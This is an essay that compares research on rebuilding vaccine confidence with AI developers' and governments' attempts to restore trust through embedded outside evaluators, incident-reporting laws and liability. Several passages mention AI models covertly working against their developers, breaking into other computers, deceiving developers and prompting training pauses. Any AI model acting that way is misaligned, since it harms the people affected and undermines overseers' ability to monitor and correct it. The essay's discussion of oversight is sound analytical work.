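Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported the best-known trial of this kind in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014). In 2011 they surveyed 1,759 American parents about vaccines, and about two weeks later they randomly assigned each parent to one of five groups. One group read an explanation that MMR does not cause autism, another read a description of measles, mumps and rubella, a third read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, and a fourth saw photographs of children with the three diseases. The comparison group read an article about feeding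 birds.

None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would give MMR to a future child, although the correction made them less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. Among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, 45% of those who read the correction said they were very likely to vaccinate, compared with 70% of those who read about birds. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents gave up the claim about autism and then thought of other objections to defend their attitude.

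The frightening messages also had unwanted effects. Among parents with the least favourable views, 13.8% thought serious side effects from MMR were very likely after the measles story, compared with 7.7% after the bird article. The photographs of sick children increased belief in a link with autism. Danish campaigners later made heavy use of stories about illness, and their campaign succeeded, perhaps because such stories can work in practice or perhaps for other reasons.

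This trial supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. If the groups were equal in size, the drop from 70% to 45% is based on about 120 parents in each. Those parents scored an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they were not committed opponents of vaccination. They read one text, with no named source, and said whether they would vaccinate a future child.

Anderson describes a similar result from a 2015 study of about 1,000 Americans, in which researchers tried to correct the belief that the flu vaccine can give people flu. Fewer participants believed it afterwards, but participants became more worried about safety and less willing to have the vaccine. The psychologist Philipp Schmid told Anderson that repeating a myth may reinforce it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correction weakened belief in the myth in both studies.

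Other research is more encouraging. In 2019 the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in which correcting political claims did not strengthen false beliefs. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, an expert's statistics on the safety and effectiveness of vaccines increased support for vaccination. That trial also included a story about parents whose child had suffered a side effect. On its own, the story had no significant effect on nearly all the measures, so a single account does not always outweigh the data.

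Corrections therefore seem unlikely to strengthen the belief they target. Nyhan's result is still important, because a parent can accept that MMR does not cause autism and still refuse the vaccine. A health department that measured only belief in the myth would have counted the correction as a success.

Talking with parents may raise vaccination more than giving them a leaflet alone. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* reviews a trial in which some parents received a leaflet about MMR and others also had in-person help with the decision. Significantly more of the parents who had help reported vaccinating their child. In a later trial, an online guide did better than a leaflet. Unlike the parents in Nyhan's trials, these parents were deciding about a real child, but the review describes their own reports, which may differ from medical records.

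### Is it better to make vaccination easy?

Noel Brewer and four colleagues reviewed the research on vaccination behaviour in 2017. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Increasing Vaccination*, they concluded that the most effective measures act directly on what people do. They found little evidence that campaigns to change attitudes work. Most people already receive most vaccines on their doctor's advice. Many others are willing but don't get round to being vaccinated, and very few refuse every vaccine.

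Brewer explains in *What Works to Increase Vaccination Uptake* that earlier researchers had expected more from persuasion because people with more confidence in vaccines get vaccinated more often. But in trials designed to raise confidence, uptake generally stayed the same, even in some where confidence rose. Telling people more about the danger of a disease also made no appreciable difference across 16 studies.

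One possible reason is that most messages change opinions too little to affect a decision. Another is that getting vaccinated builds confidence, which may partly explain why confident people are more likely to have been vaccinated.

Measures that work without changing minds did better in trials. They include reminders, appointments that go ahead unless a parent cancels, and rewards or requirements. How officials carry them out matters a great deal. In one trial, fewer than 1% of families received a reminder when clinics were responsible for sending it, compared with 87% when the county health department was.

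Brewer considers a doctor's recommendation the most powerful influence on vaccination, though most of the evidence for this does not come from trials. Brewer's team trained doctors to tell parents that a child was due for a vaccine instead of opening a discussion about it. HPV vaccination rose by 5% within three months of the one-hour training.

England ran a large reminder campaign in 2023 and 2024, after MMR coverage had fallen again. *MMR vaccine catch-up campaign a success, says UKHSA* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that family doctors gave more than 180,000 additional doses and that 13% of previously unvaccinated children under five had their first dose. The other 87% remained unvaccinated, so reminders alone did not close the gap. Coverage rose most in several ethnic groups where it had been low. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the vaccinated children would have had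 the vaccine anyway.

There is strong evidence that making vaccination easy raises uptake in ordinary times, but this may not hold just after a scare. Reminders help parents who forgot an appointment, but they do little for parents who cancelled because of a documentary, and might even annoy them. After the Danish scare, reminders probably helped most with the many families who had put off the vaccine and no longer feared it.

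### Does openness about drawbacks raise trust?

Officials who learn of a side effect have to decide how much to say about it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this choice in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read clear information about a vaccine's good features, clear information about its bad ones, or vague reassurance.

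Clear information about drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have it, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. These results give officials little reason to expect that being vague about drawbacks will raise uptake.

People appear to have judged the vaccine and the authorities separately, as in the early polls on the Johnson & Johnson pause. An agency that wants to be believed about the next vaccine may reasonably accept lower demand for this one, but people who hesitate may catch the disease in the meantime.

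In a British trial in April 2021, researchers compared messages urging people to have a COVID-19 vaccine with a version that set out its benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, according to a summary from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. People with neutral or negative views, whom health officials most need to reach, trusted it slightly more.

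*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests what can happen when officials are less open. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. But people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusted the government might blame it afterwards.

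This evidence doesn't show that openness can restore trust after a scare. In Petersen's experiments the authorities volunteered the bad news, but parents who had already learned of a risk from a television documentary might see the same information from officials as a late confession.

### Compensation and safety monitoring

Some governments responded to scares by creating institutions. In 1979 Britain introduced a payment for people severely disabled by vaccination, after a campaign by parents who blamed the whooping cough vaccine. The United States set up a larger scheme in 1986, when lawsuits over the same vaccine were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on vaccines pays for it, and families don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The same law required doctors to report certain illnesses that occurred after vaccination, which led to the reporting system VAERS.

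The case for compensation rests partly on fairness. Parents vaccinate to protect other people's children as well as their own, so the public should help the few who are harmed. It is much less clear whether compensation also builds trust. Whooping cough vaccination recovered in Britain during the 1980s, but by then parents had also seen epidemics. In the United States, coverage had not fallen, so the new scheme had no decline to reverse. Some parents might even take a payment as proof that a vaccine is dangerous.

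Better monitoring has a clearer practical benefit because it finds real faults. In April 2010 Australia's chief medical officer suspended flu vaccination for children under five after reports of convulsions. Investigators attributed 99 cases to the vaccine and traced the problem to one brand. Doctors resumed using the other brands at the end of July.

King and Leask interviewed 25 Sydney parents over the following year. One said the suspension was reassuring because it proved the safety system worked. Most remembered only that something had gone wrong, and some wondered whether children had died. Although 16 of the interviews took place after the other brands had returned, no parent mentioned knowing they were back. Several had dropped or delayed plans to vaccinate their child against flu, but nearly all still trusted the routine childhood vaccines.

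The sample is too small to show how common these views were, but the parents' accounts suggest why people may give good monitoring so little credit. The parents could all have heard the alarm on the news. The explanation came out in a series of official reports, the last 13 months later, and the investigation couldn't reassure parents who never heard about it.

### What mandates did to coverage and confidence

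Governments can also require vaccination. California ended personal-belief exemptions from school vaccine requirements in 2016. Italy made ten vaccines a condition of school entry in 2017, as Anderson reports, and France raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from three to eleven in 2018.

Coverage rose after all three laws. Measles outbreaks may explain part of the rise, because both Italy and California had recently had them. Italy had recorded more than 4,000 cases and two deaths in little over a year, which could have persuaded some parents without any law. But trials elsewhere also support requirements, and parents have a strong reason to vaccinate a child who would otherwise lose a school place. Still, Brewer notes that American school requirements have not raised HPV vaccination among adolescent girls.

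Confidence in vaccines rose in France and Italy, where it should have fallen if compulsion had made people resentful. de Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that more French people strongly agreed that vaccines were safe, important and effective in December 2019 than in November 2015. France started from one of the lowest levels in the world, with only 8.9% strongly agreeing that vaccines were safe. In Italy, belief in vaccine safety rose between 2018 and late 2019.

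The laws probably did not cause the rise in confidence, because confidence also rose in Finland, Ireland and Britain, which had not made childhood vaccination compulsory. De Figueiredo and colleagues did not set out to test mandates, and a national average could hide a minority who became angrier. After California ended personal exemptions, some parents obtained medical ones, which suggests that the law had not changed their minds. *Randomised cluster trial to support informed parental decision-making for the MMR vaccine* had noted earlier that refusal of MMR increased in the United States and parts of Europe even where vaccination was compulsory. The French and Italian figures show at most that a country can make vaccination compulsory without an obvious loss of confidence.

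### When belief and behaviour move apart

England has the longest record of both vaccination coverage and parents' beliefs about vaccines. Edelstein and colleagues, several of whom worked for the agency that ran the vaccination programme, compared coverage with a regular survey of parents. The coverage figures here are for the combined vaccine against whooping cough, polio and other diseases, not for MMR.

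| Year | Parents who vaccinate automatically when a dose is due | Parents who had come across something that might put them off | Coverage at age two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 61% | 23% | 94% |
| 2009–10 | 75% | 17% | 95% |
| 2014–15 | 90% | 12% | 96% |
| 2018–19 | 91% | 8% | 94% |

The share of parents who vaccinated without hesitation rose by 30 points, but coverage ended where it had begun. Many parents in 2004–05 must have worried about the vaccine but accepted it anyway, so there were few refusers left to persuade. MMR coverage had further to recover, and it rose along with confidence until 2013–14. It then fell by 2.3 points over the next five years, although confidence stayed high.

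Edelstein and colleagues concluded that opposition to vaccines was not causing this later decline. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the share of babies who had the first dose of the combined vaccine by six months rose from 95.7% to 96.2%, while the share who had completed the course by 12 months fell from 93.2% to 92.0%. Parents who object to a vaccine would probably refuse the first dose. Those who accept the first and miss the third more likely forgot, moved house or couldn't get an appointment, though a baby's reaction may have put a few off. By March 2024, only 85% of five-year-olds had received both doses of MMR, according to *Evaluating the impact of national and regional measles catch-up activity*, and the pandemic had added to the problem.

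The link between confidence and vaccination is also weak across countries. When de Figueiredo and colleagues compared the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe with the share of parents who had vaccinated a child, the correlation was 0.28. Differences in that belief would account for only about 8% of the variation in vaccination between countries. The correlation was stronger, at 0.45, for the belief that vaccines are important. Both correlations may understate the true link, because the survey counted parents as having vaccinated if any of their children had ever had a single childhood vaccine.

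Reminders, requirements and Japan's renewed recommendation all give parents a reason or an opportunity to vaccinate, whatever they believe. In England, parents' confidence in vaccination seems to have recovered for a different reason. In 2002, a third of parents had come across something that made them doubt vaccination, but only 9% had in a later survey that Independent Nurse reports. Officials' patient answers may have helped, but parents were also hearing far fewer frightening stories.

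Some of the fear outlasted the publicity. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* reports that worried English parents still cite Wakefield's paper. In a study during a measles outbreak in Merseyside, more than half the respondents named autism as a concern. Coverage can stay high for years despite such fears, but they leave a vaccination programme vulnerable if another scare revives them.

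Even if officials can raise vaccination coverage without changing people's beliefs about vaccines, they can't ignore those beliefs. Brewer points out that most of the policies that work best depend on public confidence. For example, legislators have to pass a school vaccination requirement and keep it in force, which is harder if many of their voters think the vaccine is dangerous.

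## What have AI developers and governments tried, and does it restore trust?

AI developers have let outside evaluators into their offices, reported their own models' misbehaviour and paused some training, and governments have started to require incident reports. There is little evidence so far that any of this restores trust. Most polls were taken before the new measures, and most experiments on repairing trust test how people react to a mistake by one robot or one job applicant. One company has also given people a new reason to doubt its openness by dismissing three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned their contact with an outside evaluator.

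### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used to work under tighter restrictions. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026). A company with that power can block an unfavourable report, so readers learn less from a favourable one.

In October Anthropic offered better terms. Six METR employees now work in its offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides for itself whether a passage qualifies.

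Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators and relies on them to publish reasoned conclusions. The evaluators could then vouch for AI somewhat as family doctors vouch for vaccines.

In a November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR said it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers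 know roughly what is missing but can't check the conclusions themselves.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic used. This is better evidence of METR's independence than any contract term. The disagreement was mild, though, and a harder test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

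### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

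| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on what the public will learn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Mowshowitz |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | The first assessment covers only that run | Mowshowitz |
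| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

The limit on what Transluce can make public matters because OpenAI's September pause followed an incident with a research model. If Transluce had studied a model like that, it could not have published the results while OpenAI kept the model in-house. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is not really an outside body.

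Other terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and the right to explain the limits of their work in public was essential to the deal.

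Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without being approved by OpenAI in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

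OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers often give companies this time, because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. But the delay would also let a company present bad news as a problem it had already solved.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he thinks it breaks Altman's promise. Altman might have done more for trust by making a smaller promise and keeping it fully. But most Americans will probably never read these terms, just as none of the Sydney parents mentioned the return of the suspended flu vaccines.

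### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

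The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. NPR reports that after the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back.

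Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The episode could still damage trust in outside assessment, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who has seen OpenAI fire three colleagues may tell evaluators less, even if the firings were justified.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Some parents in the MMR focus groups suspected that their own doctors had something to gain. Gyges (2026) raises a similar doubt about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces some of its funding to a philanthropic group whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would have to decline the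 audit.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them.

METR says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest that it can't remove, and it has published its full policy on this. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR didn't mean to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges's criticism is therefore strongest against the comparison with bank examiners. METR's social ties don't show that its findings are wrong, and its public disagreement with Anthropic counts in its favour, but a suspicious reader can't easily rule out favouritism.

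The objection that companies can withdraw access is harder to answer. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Vaccine manufacturers cannot refuse their regulators this kind of access.

American policy has relied on voluntary access too. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would accept outside safety assessments in place of new federal rules. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

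Independent evaluators also need expertise in the system they are testing, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out. She also notes that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret.

### Incident reports and the laws that require them

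Companies have also begun to publish their models' failures. Anthropic gave an account of the break-ins, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In the COVID-19 experiments, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust in the authorities, so these reports might help the companies' reputations even while they make the models look worse. But OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and six cases with no total to compare them with can't show how often its models misbehave.

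Governments have made some reporting compulsory. The table describes the duties that apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty in effect since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
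| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

SB 53's definitions leave gaps in what developers must report. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody, its developer may not have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 might not have been reportable in California.

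The public also sees little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. By contrast, anyone, including a parent, can submit a report to VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, and anyone can search the results. Because VAERS is so open, campaigners often present unverified reports as proof of harm. Confidential reports avoid this problem and may still help officials find a dangerous fault, but they can't reassure people who never see them.

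The effect of these laws on trust would be hard to measure. American opinion of AI did not improve in the year SB 53 took effect, but few Americans are likely to have heard of the law.

OpenAI has also paused some training, for two weeks in August and again in late September, much as health agencies suspend a vaccine they suspect is unsafe. Quinnipiac conducted its September interviews during the second pause, but its poll has no earlier figure for trust in AI leaders, so we can't tell from it whether the pause raised trust.

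### Compensation and liability

Several legal scholars have proposed compensating people harmed by AI without requiring proof of negligence, as the American vaccine injury scheme does. Most of these proposals concern medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) includes a special no-fault system among its options. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation because it is hard to tell who is at fault when a doctor follows a machine's advice.

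The main objection to a compensation fund is that it could make developers less careful. A company that pays a fixed levy and can't be sued saves nothing by preventing an accident. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, so replacing lawsuits with a fund might keep evidence of recklessness hidden. Legislators could meet much of this objection by letting families sue as well, or by charging a higher levy to developers with worse safety records.

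Deciding whom to pay would be harder. The American vaccine scheme has a table of recognised injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. A family whose case fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. Researchers could draw up that table because they had studied the vaccines for years. Nobody could yet write such a table for chatbots. If a man kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot, there is no agreed background rate to show how likely his death was without it.

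The vaccine scheme also protects manufacturers because the government wants nearly every child vaccinated. The case for protecting AI companies is weaker, because no government needs nearly everyone to use a chatbot.

The European Union has put more weight on liability. Its revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. No one knows whether either approach would raise trust, and there is no clear evidence that compensation has done so even in the vaccine schemes.

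### What people say they want

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

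People can want things that conflict. In the same poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that the results don't show how people would rank staying ahead against safety.

Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports on a March survey that made 2,012 American adults choose between priorities. Their top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. The researchers also examined what 110 large companies had published about AI. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, and 27 mentioned human oversight. The paper concludes that companies could win trust by showing how they manage the risks.

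That may be right, but the survey measured priorities and didn't test whether meeting them changes anyone's mind. Someone who supports independent standards may expect them to make AI safer and still not trust the companies. Legislators can use surveys like this to learn what voters would support, but not to reliably predict trust.

### Experiments on repairing trust

Certification is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested directly. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label from an independent auditor increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. However, the survey did not test labels on people who had just heard that the system had failed, and a label may be less convincing after a scandal.

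In a British experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people about officials or AI systems handling tax, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but left people feeling less in control. Both trust and the sense of control fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that an AI system's decisions were hard to understand, challenge or reverse. These results suggest that giving people a way to appeal might help, but the experiment did not test whether fixing these problems restores trust.

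Experiments on regaining trust after actual mistakes mostly involve robots. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had a robot guide people badly through a simulated building. An apology or a promise to do better worked if the robot gave it when people next had to decide whether to follow it, but had little effect if given straight after the mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making errors. None of the four fully restored trust after repeated failures, and denials were least effective.

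Unlike a clumsy robot's mistake, a company's failure raises the question of whether anyone acted dishonestly. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant who had once filed an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. When later evidence showed that she was guilty, an apology worked better.

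An honest explanation may therefore be enough after a technical error such as the faulty GPT-4o update, but someone who believes a company hid a danger may take an apology as a confession. The accountant example may not apply fully to companies, though, because it involved one person in a short video, while a company has thousands of employees and a record people already know.

Researchers could study the real problem more directly after the next AI incident. They would randomly assign people to see the developer's explanation, an outside evaluator's report, news of a legal penalty, or nothing, then measure their trust in the developer immediately and again months later.

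### O'Neill's case for trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to the aim of restoring trust. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and in later talks, she argued that more trust is not a sensible goal in itself, because people do badly by trusting the untrustworthy. She said institutions should first become trustworthy, then give people the means to judge whether they are competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

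O'Neill also doubts that transparency is enough, because an institution can publish a lot of information that nobody can use. She recommends that those who want trust make themselves vulnerable to the people they serve, as a shop does when it offers refunds. By this standard, legal liability and an evaluator's right to publish bad news are better grounds for trust than a long system card. The distrust of the 74% of Americans with little or no trust in AI leaders should be treated as a problem only once someone has shown that the leaders deserve more trust.

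During the MMR scare, the vaccine was trustworthy and the evidence for it was public, yet vaccination fell and measles came back. Officials who cared only about deserving trust would have had no reason to survey worried parents or write leaflets for them, and more children might have caught the disease. O'Neill could answer that those parents had plenty of evidence but little they could use, and that a patient conversation with a nurse gave them a better way to judge.

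Her answer works less well when people can't judge the adviser either. Someone who can't assess Anthropic's models will also struggle to assess METR's methods, its funding or the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report. Most people eventually have to rely on someone they can't check, and they may choose badly.

Even so, O'Neill's order of priorities suits AI better than it suits childhood vaccination, because the evidence behind AI safety claims is weaker and people who wait for more evidence rarely put others at risk.
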